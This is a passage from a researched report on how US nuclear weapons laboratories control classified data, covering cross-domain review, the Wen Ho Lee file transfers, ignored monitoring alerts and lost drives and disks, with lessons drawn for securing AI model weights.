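| Guard | Forbidden file types, known malware and marked secrets | Unmarked secrets, or new malware in a permitted file type |

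The SolarWinds attack of 2020 shows why checksums and scans aren't enough. The attackers hid malware in a genuine software update before the company signed and distributed it, so the signature was valid. If an administrator had copied the update to a classified network, a data diode wouldn't have stopped it.

Once inside, the malware couldn't have sent data out over the diode, but it could have deleted files, spread through the encrypted links to other laboratories, or hidden stolen data in a file that somebody would later take out. Weapons scientists have particular reason to fear code that introduces small, unnoticed errors into a calculation, because they can't check the results with a nuclear test.

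Even so, an automated system may be safer than moving files by hand. Until recently, some users of the Defense Department's computing services had to burn software onto CDs to move it between unclassified and classified systems. In June 2025 the department's information systems agency announced that it had approval to use a cross-domain solution from Amazon instead (Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*). An automated system can apply the same checks to every file and leave fewer disks that could be lost. But attackers who find a way past its checks can use it repeatedly.

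### Bringing a result down

Suppose the scientist has finished a classified calculation and wants to publish a table of results that she believes is unclassified. At Livermore she needs approval from her division leader or department head, and has to specify what kinds of files she wants to move. She must renew this permission every year. Without it, she can put files in the TO folder on the classified side, but they won't be transferred.

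She copies the table into that folder as a text file and contacts a derivative classifier, someone trained and authorized to use official guides to decide whether a file is classified. Her part of the laboratory has assigned her to a pool of classifiers who know her kind of work, and only someone in that pool can approve her file.

According to LLNL's instructions for reviewers, the classifier first moves the file into an area that the scientist can't reach, so that she can't change it after the review begins. The classifier then copies the file to another classified computer, reads it in a text editor, and asks a second classifier to confirm the decision.

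If both classifiers agree the file is unclassified, the first marks it as passed and enters a description of its type. Operators then transfer it by tape, which takes another hour or two. If the file fails, the software deletes it and overwrites the disk space it occupied. Either way, the system adds the decision to a record the scientist can read.

The table is now on an unclassified laboratory computer, but the scientist may need another review before she can publish it. Los Alamos, for example, has a separate system for scientific papers that staff want to release to the public.

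Even plain text can contain things a reviewer won't see. Some old text formats let one line print on top of another, so an ordinary viewer would show only the second. In 2001 Livermore gave its reviewers a program called MOLE that displayed these hidden lines and rang the computer's bell at each one. It also counted unusual characters. If they made up more than 1 per cent of a file, MOLE reported the file as non-text and did not display it.

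The rules for downward transfers were once looser. Livermore had four categories of user, and special permits let some files through with less review. By June 2000 it had cut the categories to two: users who could send files down after a review, and users who couldn't send them at all. Livermore gave only a general security reason for dropping the permits, but the change came within months of the arrest of Wen Ho Lee, who had moved weapons codes off a classified system at Los Alamos. Later that year, Livermore warned users that some files might need two reviews, and a second reviewer is now required.

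### Why a large file is harder to review than a page

A classifier needs more than the words on a page to decide whether it is safe to release. A temperature or a density may be harmless in a general physics paper but revealing beside the name of a particular weapon. The classifier has to know the subject well enough to see what an expert abroad could work out. Two careful classifiers may disagree, and the scientist has to wait while they discuss it.

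Reviewers can't read a binary file the way they read text. It might hold a picture, a compiled program or the state of a simulation, and its contents mean little without the software that made it. Livermore's reviewers have to reject any binary file that comes through the normal route to a lower classification level. Images and films go through a separate process with specially designated reviewers.

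The scientist could convert a binary file into text, but the reviewers would then have to read pages of numbers. Someone smuggling out a secret could also hide it in the last few digits of a genuine-looking table, and two honest reviewers might read the whole table without noticing. The process is therefore much better at catching careless disclosures than clever, deliberate ones.

Model weights would be extremely hard to review for release. A one-terabyte file that uses two bytes for each weight contains 500 billion numbers. Someone who read one every second would need almost 16,000 years to finish, and still wouldn't learn whether the model had memorised anything secret. Los Alamos can move OpenAI's models onto a classified machine, but if its scientists then trained one on weapons data, no classification reviewer could clear the new weights for release by reading them.

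### When the wrong person does the review

The system also depends on people knowing who is allowed to review documents. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022), an employee at Los Alamos had been reviewing documents without authority. A derivative classifier must be nominated, trained and appointed in writing, and this employee had not been appointed.

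The employee seems to have made an honest mistake. A manager had shown the employee an unofficial list of classifiers with the employee's name on it. The employee had also passed a course in classifying emails and thought that it covered other documents. The official list on Los Alamos's website was nine months out of date. The annual security training explained where to find authorised classifiers, but the employee had skipped to the test to save time.

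Los Alamos found five documents that the employee had reviewed. Authorised classifiers checked them again and agreed with every decision, and the inspectors found no sign that information had reached the wrong people. But the mistake exposed a gap in the controls. Los Alamos had two computer systems that let staff choose only from authorised classifiers, but staff didn't have to use either for documents that would stay inside the laboratory.

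In 2017, government reviewers also found that the classification office had too few staff to train and keep track of the classifiers. The shortage remained in 2019, but by August 2021 the reviewers judged that the office had enough staff. An AI company copying this system would need people who understood both its research and its secrecy rules, and those people would have to give up some of their research time.

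### Working on unclassified stand-ins

Moving things across the boundary is slow, so teams do as much as they can on unclassified machines. One way is to write a proxy application, a small program that uses a computer in much the same way as a much larger code but leaves out its secrets. LULESH, a well-known example from Livermore, simulates a simple blast wave, for which physicists already know the exact answer. A chip designer with no clearance can run it and see where the processor wastes time.

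Teams can also run a larger code on synthetic inputs. The input file might describe a plain metal sphere instead of a real weapon, in enough detail to fill the machine's memory and make its processors exchange a lot of data. Developers can use these runs to find crashes and slow sections, and can show the results to the machine's manufacturer.

Livermore and its partners held regular hackathons for El Capitan, at which laboratory programmers worked beside the manufacturers' engineers. Auten and Epperly report that some teams travelled between New Mexico and California for them, partly to get three days without distractions. Gyllenhaal expected code that compiled on small early versions of El Capitan to compile on the full machine too.

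A proxy includes only the features that its developers thought important, so it can miss a fault that depends on something they left out. To narrow down the cause, a team can build the same version of a program on the classified and unclassified systems, with the same compiler settings, and run the same unclassified test on both. If the results differ, the cause is probably the machine or its software. If they agree but the classified calculation still fails, the team should look at the classified input or code that the test didn't use.

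Any fix made on the classified side must pass review before it can be added to the unclassified version. Programmers can avoid that wait by reproducing the fault on the unclassified side, correcting it there and transferring the new version to the classified side.

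## How Wen Ho Lee moved weapons codes off the classified system

In 1993 and 1994, Wen Ho Lee used his own account and ordinary commands to move nuclear weapons codes from the classified computers at Los Alamos to the unclassified side of the laboratory's system. He then copied them onto portable tapes. The software let the files through because he had labelled them unclassified. Los Alamos found out in March 1999.

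Lee, a Taiwan-born engineer, became a US citizen in 1974. He worked in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons, and held the Q clearance that the job required. His work was on programs that simulate how the weapons explode. He pleaded guilty to one felony, and prosecutors never charged him with espionage. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records Judge James Parker telling Lee at the plea hearing that there had never really been a dispute about whether he took the information, only about why.

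### One archive for four partitions

At the time, Los Alamos divided its computers into four partitions: Open (green), Administrative (blue), National Security (yellow) and Secure (red). People could use the Open partition without a security clearance, but only for unclassified work. The Secure partition was for people with Q clearances, who could do both classified and unclassified work there.

Before 1995, all four partitions kept their files in a single archive, the Common File System, according to the indictment in *United States of America vs. Wen Ho Lee*. Each file had a colour and a classification level. Red files could be stored only in red directories, while green files could be stored in red or green ones. A scientist on the Secure partition could therefore open green files, but nobody on the Open partition could open red files.

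Daukantas, in *Energy labs tighten up*, reported a disagreement over whether Los Alamos had kept its classified and unclassified systems physically separate. Chris Mechels, who had retired from the laboratory in 1994, said that it hadn't between about 1980 and 1995. Jim Danneskiold, a laboratory spokesman, said that the networks had always been physically separate. Neither the spokesman nor Mechels, who helped run a group that campaigned for employees' rights, was neutral. Danneskiold may have been right about the cables, but the prosecutors' account supports Mechels on the more important question of whether the systems were separate. Until 1995 both sides stored their files in the same archive, and a computer called Machine C could pass files from the Secure side to the Open side.

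Machine C had a legitimate use. X Division scientists often ran unclassified problems on the Secure partition because it had more computing power, then used Machine C to bring the unclassified results back down. The scientist first had to check that the file held nothing classified and mark it as unclassified. Neither the prosecutors nor Reno and Freeh described any requirement that a second person agree.

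### Typing a file's classification

Reno and Freeh gave Congress a chart, *Steps Required to Down-Partition, Download, and Create Tapes*, that breaks Lee's method into six steps:

1. He logged on to the Secure partition with his password and his "Z number", which identified him as a user.
2. He saved the files he wanted and typed "CL=U", which means "classification level equals unclassified".
3. He used Machine C to send the files down to Rho, a computer on the Open partition.
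4. He used Rho to save them in a green directory.
5. He logged on to a colleague's computer outside X Division and put a tape in its drive.
6. He opened the green directory and copied the files to the tape.

Lee usually bundled the files into archives before moving them, and afterwards deleted the relabelled copies from his red directory. He ended up with 19 archives. According to Reno and Freeh, the copying took nearly 40 hours over 70 days. The file system's records showed hours of failed attempts before he found a method that worked.

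The files were equivalent to about 400,000 pages but took up only a little over 800 megabytes. Prosecutors classed 15 of the archives as Secret and four as Confidential. The archives included design codes for both stages of a thermonuclear weapon and materials data in plain text, which other computers could easily read. One code came in a version for an ordinary Sun workstation. This version lacked some of the physics in the supercomputer version but would run without changes. Another archive contained 25 smaller files, 22 of them unclassified, so a reviewer who opened only a few could easily have missed the classified ones.

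The software could check whether a file was labeled unclassified, but not whether the label was correct. This gave some protection against mistakes, because a classified file kept its classification until somebody deliberately changed it. It gave almost no protection against a user willing to type the wrong label, because nobody else had to judge whether the file was safe to move.

Livermore's two-reviewer rule now guards against this weakness. An AI company could easily recreate Machine C's weakness by letting engineers take any file off a protected cluster once they had tagged it as a log or test result. Someone could then remove model weights by giving the file the wrong tag.

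### From the open network to tape

Some of the files stayed on the Open partition for more than five years. Anyone with Lee's Z number and password, or a hacker who got into the system, could have reached them from any computer on the internet. At a hearing in December 1999, Lee's lawyer pointed out that Lee had protected the files with three passwords. According to *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee*, Stephen Younger, the laboratory's head of nuclear weapons work, replied that the number of passwords hardly mattered if the system was open to the public.

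Investigators found that someone at the University of California, Los Angeles, had used Lee's password in 1994 to log in to the laboratory's computers over the internet. His daughter, a mathematics student at the university, testified that she had done it to play a computer game, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. Officials said they had seen no sign that unauthorised people had opened the weapons codes. But the laboratory put most of its unclassified servers behind a firewall only between August 1998 and March 1999.

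Copying the files to tape took more effort. In 1993 and 1994, X Division's scientists didn't have their own tape drives and needed help from the division's computer specialist, who might have asked what was on the tape.

Lee went instead to a colleague in another division, whose workstation had a tape drive but couldn't connect to the Secure partition. That restriction didn't stop him, because the files were already on the open side. Robert Messemer, an FBI agent, testified that the colleague taught Lee to make tapes and left him a login name and password on a piece of paper. The workstation was in a trailer whose doors, according to Messemer, people often left open day and night. Lee copied the files in the evenings and at weekends.

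He listed these tapes in a notebook as A to M. Nine of the tapes he made in this period held classified data, and together they contained 17 of the 19 archives.

### Why tape N was easier

From 1995, Los Alamos kept open and secure work in separate file systems on separate networks. Lee made one more tape, tape N, in 1997. By then the laboratory let users attach tape drives directly to the secure system, so he copied the files at his own workstation in X Division. This was much easier than making the earlier tapes, because he didn't need to relabel anything, use Machine C or borrow a colleague's computer.

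Reno and Freeh said that tape N held the latest data on nuclear testing, which would have made the earlier tapes much more useful. The laboratory had closed the shared archive, but its new rule on tape drives gave users a more direct way to remove data. Even a perfect air gap between the networks would not have prevented this, because the data on the tape never passed between them.

### The alert nobody investigated

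Los Alamos had a monitoring program called NADIR (Network Anomaly Detection and Intrusion Recording) that profiled how each scientist normally used the computers and raised an alert when something looked unusual. In 1993 it flagged Lee's transfers. An official who knew about the alert didn't act on it or tell the FBI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001).

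The Department of Energy told the committee that NADIR flagged an average of 180 users a week. The program was new, and many scientists were moving data at the time because the laboratory was changing its computing environment. At that rate, staff would have had more than 9,000 alerts a year to investigate, most of them probably triggered by innocent activity.

The committee suggested comparing the alerts with a list of people already under investigation. Lee wouldn't have been on that list in 1993, when NADIR flagged him, because the FBI had closed an earlier investigation of him in 1984. He would have been on it in 1994, when the FBI started investigating his unreported acquaintance with a senior Chinese weapons scientist, but NADIR's records for that year have gone missing.

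A more useful rule would have been to look first at alerts about large transfers from the Secure partition to the Open one. Staff could have opened a few of the files and asked a weapons scientist what they were, without needing to suspect anyone.

The FBI missed another chance in November 1996, when it asked for access to Lee's computer. Lee had signed a form in April 1995 agreeing to monitoring, but a counterintelligence official at Los Alamos failed to find it. FBI lawyers then decided that agents needed a warrant. The committee believed that agents could have read the monitoring records without one and would have discovered the transfers nearly three years earlier.

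The laboratory also kept an audit trail that linked each transfer to a user's Z number. Investigators did not examine it until 1999, when they were able to reconstruct Lee's steps and establish what the files contained. Nobody had used the trail to stop him, and it probably didn't deter him much, since laboratory officials said few people knew how much the system tracked.

### Two and a half years under suspicion

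Lee made tape N while the FBI was investigating him. The bureau had opened a full investigation in May 1996 because it suspected him of a different leak, but he kept his access to weapons secrets until December 1998. The Justice Department later asked Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, to review the investigation. *Wen Ho Lee's Continuing Access to Nuclear Weapons Secrets*, a chapter of his review, explains why Lee kept his access for so long.

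At first the FBI wanted Lee to stay where he was, because moving him might warn him that he was a suspect. The laboratory's director, Sig Hecker, agreed in July 1996. But in August 1997, FBI Director Louis Freeh told the Department of Energy to "take that right off the table", meaning it should no longer leave Lee in place for the FBI's sake. Deputy Secretary Betsy Moler thought Freeh was "freelancing" and didn't take the remark as the FBI's real position. By the end of October, the FBI knew the department had no plans to restrict Lee's access.

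Officials at the laboratory and the FBI also reasoned that Lee had already seen the important designs and wasn't working on anything new. Bellows's team thought the point was the information he could still reach. X Division's vault alone held 50,000 classified documents in 1996. Los Alamos had considered installing a palm reader at the door, which could have kept Lee out without making him suspicious. The department refused the request, but more than a year later FBI staff wrongly believed that the laboratory had tightened access to the vault.

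Los Alamos finally withdrew Lee's access on 23 December 1998, after he told a polygraph examiner about previously unreported contacts with Chinese scientists. He tried to get back into his section of X Division five times that evening and again at 3:30 the next morning. Lee later wrote that he had wanted to keep working on a scientific paper.

Lee could no longer get through the doors, but on 4 January 1999 he asked the computer help desk to restore his account on the X Division server. The staff reactivated it because nobody, including Lee, had told them that the laboratory had blocked it for security reasons. He deleted more than 360 files between 20 January and 10 February. When he found that the system was keeping backup copies, the help desk explained how to delete those too.

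In March, FBI agents searched Lee's office and found a one-page list of files. An X Division physicist recognised the descriptions as weapons information and saw that the files had been in an unclassified directory. The laboratory recovered the directory's contents from its archive by the end of the month. On 2 April, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered all three weapons laboratories to suspend scientific work on their classified computers.

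### How secret the files were

Lee maintained that the files weren't classified when he copied them. They were marked "Protect As Restricted Data" (PARD), which the laboratory used for large amounts of scientific data that kept changing. PARD ranked fifth on a nine-level security scale and wasn't a classification such as Secret or Confidential. The government gave the files those classifications only after Los Alamos fired Lee in March 1999, and prosecutors reportedly accepted that the change came later. The charges could therefore give the false impression that he had copied files already marked Secret.

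But information can be Restricted Data by law regardless of its label, so the marking doesn't settle whether this information was secret. PARD also meant that users had to protect a file as if it were Restricted Data, so marking it unclassified was still wrong. Lee wrote in his 2001 book that leaving the files on the open system and making the tapes outside the secure area had been a security violation.

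PARD made the user's label an even less reliable safeguard. Scientists produced data faster than anyone could classify it file by file, so the laboratory gave it this holding label and relied on users to treat it carefully. AI researchers also produce many intermediate files, including copies of a model saved during training, and would be tempted to handle them the same way.

Expert witnesses disagreed sharply about how much harm the files could do. In August 2000 John Richter, a veteran weapons expert, disputed Younger's testimony about the strategic balance, telling the court that 99 per cent of the information was publicly available. He thought a foreign power could use the codes to help design weapons, but not to produce a complete design. He considered the data from more than 1,000 US nuclear tests to be the most valuable secrets.

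Reno and Freeh objected that the defence's experts admitted they hadn't examined the tapes. They also said Lee's files included data from actual nuclear tests. If they were right, Lee had copied some of the material Richter considered most valuable. Parker found the defence's evidence strong enough to doubt whether the files could still be called crown jewels. But the Senate committee, though very critical of the government, concluded that officials were right to call them extremely sensitive.

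### Lee's explanation

Lee said he had made the tapes as backups, in case the laboratory changed its operating system again or the computers crashed. He had chosen obvious file names and kept his instructions in a notebook labelled "How to Download Files". Other employees said people commonly moved files between the classified and unclassified computers, particularly after the network split in December 1994. Lee's lawyer said another possible reason was that Lee wanted to avoid opening and closing a safe every morning and night.

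Prosecutors argued that Lee had been building a private library. Colleagues were ready to testify that his job gave him no reason to collect so much, and that he had little involvement with much of the material. Agents also found three documents in his office that were missing their classification markings, and somebody had cut the markings off the pages of one of them. Prosecutors suggested at one point that he wanted to improve his chances of finding a job abroad. They named eight governments he might have meant to help, including those of China, Taiwan, Australia and Switzerland.

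Lee's explanation that he was making backups is more consistent with his careful notebook than with the range of files he copied. He deleted the files once he was under investigation, which looks bad, but he might have done so out of fear even if he had never meant to give them to anyone. The FBI found no direct evidence that he had passed classified information to a foreign government.

### The espionage investigation and the charge of profiling

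The investigation that led to Lee began with a different suspected crime. In 1995 a Chinese national gave US officials documents containing classified details of the W88, a modern US warhead. The Department of Energy concluded in 1996 that Lee and his wife, who had also worked at Los Alamos, were the most logical suspects, though it said there could be others. The FBI then focused almost entirely on the Lees.

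Bellows found that the department had made "misleading representations" about Lee and that the FBI had spent years investigating the wrong crime. By November 1999 agents had reportedly traced errors in the Chinese document to one of the organisations that assembled the finished weapons, possibly Sandia, its contractor Lockheed Martin or the Navy. The FBI had been looking for evidence that Lee gave away a warhead design in the 1980s, and it missed what he was doing with his computer in the 1990s.

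Lee said that the government had made him a scapegoat because he was the only Asian American in X Division. Reno and Freeh denied that his ethnicity had played any part. The Senate committee also called the charge of ethnic profiling unfounded, because Lee's conduct had given investigators reason to suspect him. In 1982, for example, he had telephoned a scientist under investigation for espionage, and later denied the call until the FBI showed that it knew about it.

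Evidence in the same report suggests that ethnicity played some part. The report reprints two senators' summary of the information behind the FBI's 1997 surveillance request, including the claim that Chinese intelligence particularly targeted ethnic Chinese people living abroad. Agents could have had good reasons to suspect Lee and still have given his ethnicity too much weight. Parker had ordered the government to produce documents relating to Lee's claim of selective prosecution, but the case ended before he ruled on that claim.

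### The plea

Prosecutors indicted Lee on 59 counts in December 1999. Thirty-nine were under the Atomic Energy Act and carried a possible life sentence. He spent most of the next nine months in solitary confinement. In August 2000 Messemer admitted that some of his earlier testimony was inaccurate, including his claim that Lee had lied to the colleague with the tape drive. Prosecutors also faced a ruling that would have made them explain nuclear secrets in open court.

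On 13 September 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national defence information. The count concerned tape L, which held one of the 19 archives. The government dropped the other 58 counts, and Parker sentenced Lee to the 278 days he had already served.

Parker told Lee that he had committed a serious crime and that the length of his confinement was "not unjust". But he said the government had "terribly wronged" Lee by holding him before trial in harsh conditions, and that its top decision-makers had embarrassed the whole nation. He apologised for ordering the detention and said officials had led him astray.

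Reno and Freeh said they had accepted the deal mainly to find out what had happened to the tapes. Lee agreed to answer questions under oath for ten days. His lawyers had already said the seven missing tapes no longer existed, but just before the plea he revealed he had made copies. In December 2001 the Senate committee still described the tapes as missing.

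## Keeping track of portable media: the missing hard drives of 2000 and the missing disks of 2003 and 2004

Los Alamos reported classified hard drives or disks missing in 2000, 2003 and 2004. A person could carry them out of a vault or safe by hand, without breaking into a network. Each time, the laboratory couldn't tell from its records who had last held them. In the best-known case, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data were missing for about six weeks, and possibly five months, before someone found them behind a photocopier.

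### How custody is meant to work

Disks, tapes, portable drives and similar items that hold classified data are called classified removable media. A laboratory protects them by locking them in safes or alarmed vaults and by keeping records of which items exist, where they are and who is responsible for them.

Until the early 1990s, the Department of Energy required such records for every Secret and Top Secret item, from its creation to its destruction. Each item had a unique number. Anyone who wanted to copy a document needed permission from the person who wrote it and had to number the copy. A scientist who passed a document to a colleague got a signed receipt. Staff periodically checked the items on the shelves against the list and recorded each one they destroyed.

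These records only work well together. A number shows that a disk exists but not who has it. A receipt shows who took the disk, but staff also need to count the disks to find out whether that person has since lost it. If people destroy disks without recording it, the next count will wrongly show those disks as missing.

In everyday use, a sign-out sheet records who has taken a disk from a vault. A two-person rule bars anyone from handling the most sensitive items alone, so a thief needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. Auditors from the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, said the department had never required sign-out sheets for ordinary Secret or Top Secret material. They told a hearing, published as the House Committee on Commerce's *Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000), that they had spent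 hours searching hundreds of pages of orders and manuals for such a rule.

Good records are still a weak defence against an insider who misuses authorised access. Such a person can copy a disk and put the original back, and every later count will be correct. *Control of Classified Weapons Data at the National Weapons Laboratories* (2000), by the DOE Office of Independent Oversight and Performance Assurance, acknowledged this but argued that tracking would deter some people and make others easier to catch, especially if the laboratories also controlled access to copiers.

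### Why the department relaxed its rules

In 1990 the National Security Council, which advises the president, carried out an assessment that led to a single set of security rules for government and industry. The Department of Energy then began to drop its own stricter ones. It stopped tracking individual Secret documents unrelated to nuclear weapons in February 1991, and extended the change to Secret Restricted Data in May 1992. In January 1998 it ended most tracking of Top Secret material as well. The auditors listed the minimum rules for documents in protected areas:

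| Control | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Regular inventory | Every three years; ended 1992 | Every six months; yearly from 1995; ended 1998 |
| Unique number | Ended 1992 | Ended 1998 |
| Numbering of copies | Ended 1992 | Ended 1995 |
| Permission to copy | Ended 1992 | Ended 1998 |
| Receipt for a transfer within a site | Ended 1992 | Ended 1998 |
| Receipt for a transfer to another site | Kept | Kept |
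| Sign-out sheet | Never required | Never required |

Department officials said they wanted uniform rules for contractors and had to adapt to computers, copiers and fax machines. They were also trying to save money after the Cold War. The auditors asked for the paperwork behind the 1992 decision and received a one-page memorandum that gave no reason for it.

Tracking everything would have been expensive. The director of Los Alamos told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Dr. John C. Browne* (Browne, 2000) that his laboratory had about 6 million classified items. He estimated that listing all the Secret Restricted Data again would cost at least $60 million, and that keeping the list up to date and checking it would cost about $25 million a year. Lawrence Livermore had about a million classified documents in 2000 but formally tracked only around 5,000.

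In 1991 the General Accounting Office reported that Livermore couldn't find more than 10,000 classified documents. The department promised tighter controls, but the following year it abolished the inventories that could have shown whether the controls were working.

Sandia kept its full tracking system for Top Secret documents even though the rules no longer required it. In March 1999 the directors of all three laboratories asked the department to restore tracking for Secret and Top Secret weapons data. They said that without it, counterintelligence staff couldn't work out who had seen a particular design. The department had not restored it when the hard drives disappeared.

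The remaining rules also treated a hard drive like a paper document, even though, as Browne pointed out, the drive in some personal computers could hold more than a million pages. Under them, a collection of secrets needed no more protection than its most sensitive item, so a drive holding thousands of Secret documents could get the same protection as one Secret page.

### The emergency team's drives

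The two drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which the government set up in 1974 to help the FBI find and disable nuclear devices. Its members worked at several laboratories and had to be ready to fly anywhere at any time. At Los Alamos they kept their equipment in a vault in X Division, where Wen Ho Lee had worked.

Each drive was about the size of a deck of cards and fitted into a laptop that the team took on missions. The drives held data for dealing with improvised nuclear devices and with weapons from US and foreign stockpiles. Former senator Howard Baker and former congressman Lee Hamilton, who reviewed the case for President Clinton and the Energy Secretary, wrote that the data could help a hostile group develop a nuclear weapon (Baker and Hamilton (2000), in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*). But the drives were classified only as Secret, so Los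 Alamos didn't have to keep a numbered record of them.

Eighty-three people were on the vault's access list, and 26 of them could enter without an escort. The custodian logged visits by people who needed an escort but not visits by the 26. She sometimes left for lunch and secured the door with a cipher lock that any of the 26 could open.

Browne first told the House Committee on Armed Services, in *Security Failures at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2000), that anyone entering in the custodian's absence had to identify themselves to a guard. His head of security corrected him, saying that the rule applied only when the alarm was on, outside business hours. There were no cameras because security specialists feared that someone could intercept the signals.

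Representative Fred Upton, who chaired the Commerce subcommittee's hearing, said that roughly half of the 26 people, including the custodian, weren't on the emergency team and had no need to see what was on the drives. He also said Los Alamos hadn't changed the vault's combination since 1996, although the access list had changed. Someone who had left the programme might therefore still have known the combination.

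Browne told senators that team members didn't sign out the drives because they had to be able to grab their kit and get on a plane. That is reasonable in an emergency, but the kit also went out for drills and exercises a few times a year, when signing for it would have been little trouble. As far as Browne knew, the team checked its own equipment on these trips. He knew of no outside check and nothing that would have stopped a member from copying a drive and putting it back.

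### The fire and the delay

On 4 May 2000, a crew started a controlled burn near Los Alamos, and by 7 May it was out of control. That evening, as the town evacuated, two members of the team got permission to enter the vault and move their kit to safety. They found that the two drives were missing but didn't tell the managers who had let them in. They took a duplicate set instead, locked the vault and carried the kit to another secure site.

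The laboratory closed the next day. Employees began to return on 22 May, and the team then spent about a week looking for the drives before reporting the loss to its managers and the security division on 31 May. The Department of Energy's headquarters learned of the loss on 1 June and the FBI on 2 June, although the rules required a report within eight hours.

The department's manual required staff to report even a potential compromise immediately. Some employees still told Baker and Hamilton that the team had followed the rules, because in their view the drives weren't missing until 30 May, when staff established that nobody had sent them to another laboratory for an exercise. Without a record of who had borrowed the drives, an empty space in the kit could have meant that a colleague was using them. But laboratory managers rejected this excuse, and Baker and Hamilton thought that anyone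 who considered a three-week delay acceptable either didn't understand the rules or didn't respect them.

Once Browne knew, his staff searched every vault and office they could think of, several times, and interviewed 86 people, some more than once. They found nothing, and on 5 June Browne asked the department to take over. The FBI took charge a week later and began giving employees polygraph tests on 14 June. On 16 June, a laboratory employee found both drives behind a photocopier, inside X Division's secure area but outside the vault.

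### What investigators couldn't establish

Nobody could say for certain when the drives had left the vault. General Eugene Habiger, the department's security chief, described two witnesses' accounts at a hearing published as *Loss of National Security Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2001). One told investigators that he had seen the drives during a check on 7 April but hadn't recorded it. The other had looked at the kit on 27 April and didn't remember seeing the drives, but was sure he would have noticed if they were missing.

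By September, Baker and Hamilton thought it quite possible that the drives had been missing since January, which is hard to reconcile with the sighting on 7 April. A dated, signed checklist could have quickly shown when the drives were last there.

The two reviewers didn't interview the people whom investigators suspected of involvement, because they didn't want to interfere with the FBI. They couldn't say how the drives had left the vault or what had happened to them afterwards. They also couldn't say whether the drives had been behind the photocopier all along or someone had put them there later. A searcher could easily have missed two objects that small, so the repeated searches don't prove that someone returned them.

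Finding the drives didn't settle whether anyone had copied them. In July, Representative Bart Stupak said the FBI and the department didn't suspect espionage. He said they blamed careless handling and a possibly criminal attempt to hide it, though the investigation was ongoing.

People also disagreed about whether the old rules would have helped. Browne thought the end of detailed tracking had made a difference. Tom Bliley, the chairman of the full Commerce Committee, said the rules in force before 1992 wouldn't have prevented the incident or made it much easier to investigate. Baker and Hamilton found no evidence linking the loss to the department's rules or the lack of them, and noted that taking the drives out of the vault without accounting for them broke the existing rules.

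Bliley was probably right that the old system would not have prevented the loss. It required a count of Secret documents only every three years and had no sign-out sheet. But it would have required a receipt whenever the drives changed owners, so investigators would have had at least one person to ask, whereas under the system in place, Browne said, everybody owned such material "and therefore nobody does".

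The DOE Office of Independent Oversight and Performance Assurance noted that staff discovered the loss in a check prompted by the fire rather than in a regular inventory. Without the fire, the loss might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The office also found that Livermore and Sandia, like nearly every other site, had the same difficulty detecting a missing document or finding the person responsible for it.

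Managers disagreed about who was responsible for the emergency team's security. Some department officials thought it was the laboratory, while laboratory managers thought it was essentially the department. Los Alamos's own security staff believed the team was exempt from their normal oversight. The University of California ran the laboratory under a contract that made it responsible for security, but a former chair of its advisory committee on the laboratories told Baker and Hamilton that he hadn't known this.

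### Bar codes and encryption

Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered new controls on 19 June 2000, including a record of everyone who entered or left a vault holding classified material. By July, Los Alamos had put bar codes on nearly all of the about 65,000 portable storage devices that held Secret Restricted Data. Tracking these devices was much more manageable than tracking all 6 million classified items, and each device could hold thousands of documents.

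Stupak complained that the bar codes would let the laboratory count its devices but wouldn't show who had them, whereas his local public library knew who had borrowed each book. A bar code only identifies a disk. To know who has the disk, the laboratory also has to make people scan it every time they take it out or return it.

Richardson also ordered encryption for some of the drives that held large amounts of data. Whoever finds a lost encrypted drive can't read the data without the key. Encryption therefore still helps after every other control has failed, though not against an insider who has the key.

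Baker and Hamilton suggested a two-person rule, separate vaults for different programmes, and self-destructing disks. They also proposed that the emergency team consider receiving its data over secure communications links instead of carrying hard drives on missions. The team would then have fewer objects to lose, but it would depend on the security of a network. Browne saw a similar trade-off in keeping classified files in a few central electronic stores, where the laboratory could track every use of a file but an intruder would find everything in one place.

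### Ten missing disks, then two more

In December 2003, Los Alamos lost track of ten disks marked as classified. Officials said employees might have destroyed them as planned without properly recording it. The laboratory didn't believe the first two held weapons data, and thought the others held budget and personnel information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*.

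An early review found no sign of a threat to national security, but the University of California ordered everyone who handled classified disks to stand down, meaning to stop work while security was reviewed. A spokesman expected the stand-down to last perhaps two weeks, while staff went over the rules again. NNSA said it was "disturbed" that employees still hadn't learned to manage classified media after so many reviews.

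If officials were right about the disks, Los Alamos stopped work because of a paperwork mistake. But it couldn't safely ignore the mistake, since a disk destroyed without a record and a stolen disk both show up as missing in an inventory.

In July 2004 the laboratory reported two more disks missing. Staff had kept them in a small safe in a hallway, near a soft drink machine. Eleven employees knew the combination. The official custodian couldn't see the safe from their work area, and there were no cameras. About 200 people had access to the building and could walk up to the safe unobserved. Representative Joe Barton, who visited the laboratory that month, thought that someone had put the safe there simply because there was space (Los Angeles Times, *Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned*).

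All eleven employees denied taking the disks. They could all have been telling the truth, because someone might have destroyed or moved the disks without recording it, or the inventory might have listed disks that nobody had ever put in the safe. The laboratory said the disks held information for an upcoming test but didn't reveal exactly what. Its director, Pete Nanos, had already stopped work with removable media when Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham also ordered a suspension. Routine work across the laboratory stopped too, and researchers lost considerable time.

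Nanos threatened to dismiss employees who refused to follow stricter procedures. Betty Gunther, a union official who had worked at Los Alamos for 22 years, said that people already kept quiet about missing items because they feared their managers and the press. "Usually, it gets found," she added. Baker and Hamilton had warned of this problem in 2000, when they found morale badly damaged and urged the department to drop its policy of "zero tolerance" for security lapses. When employees are afraid to report a misplaced disk, it stays on the inventory as if it were still in its safe.

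### Why a bad inventory fails in two ways

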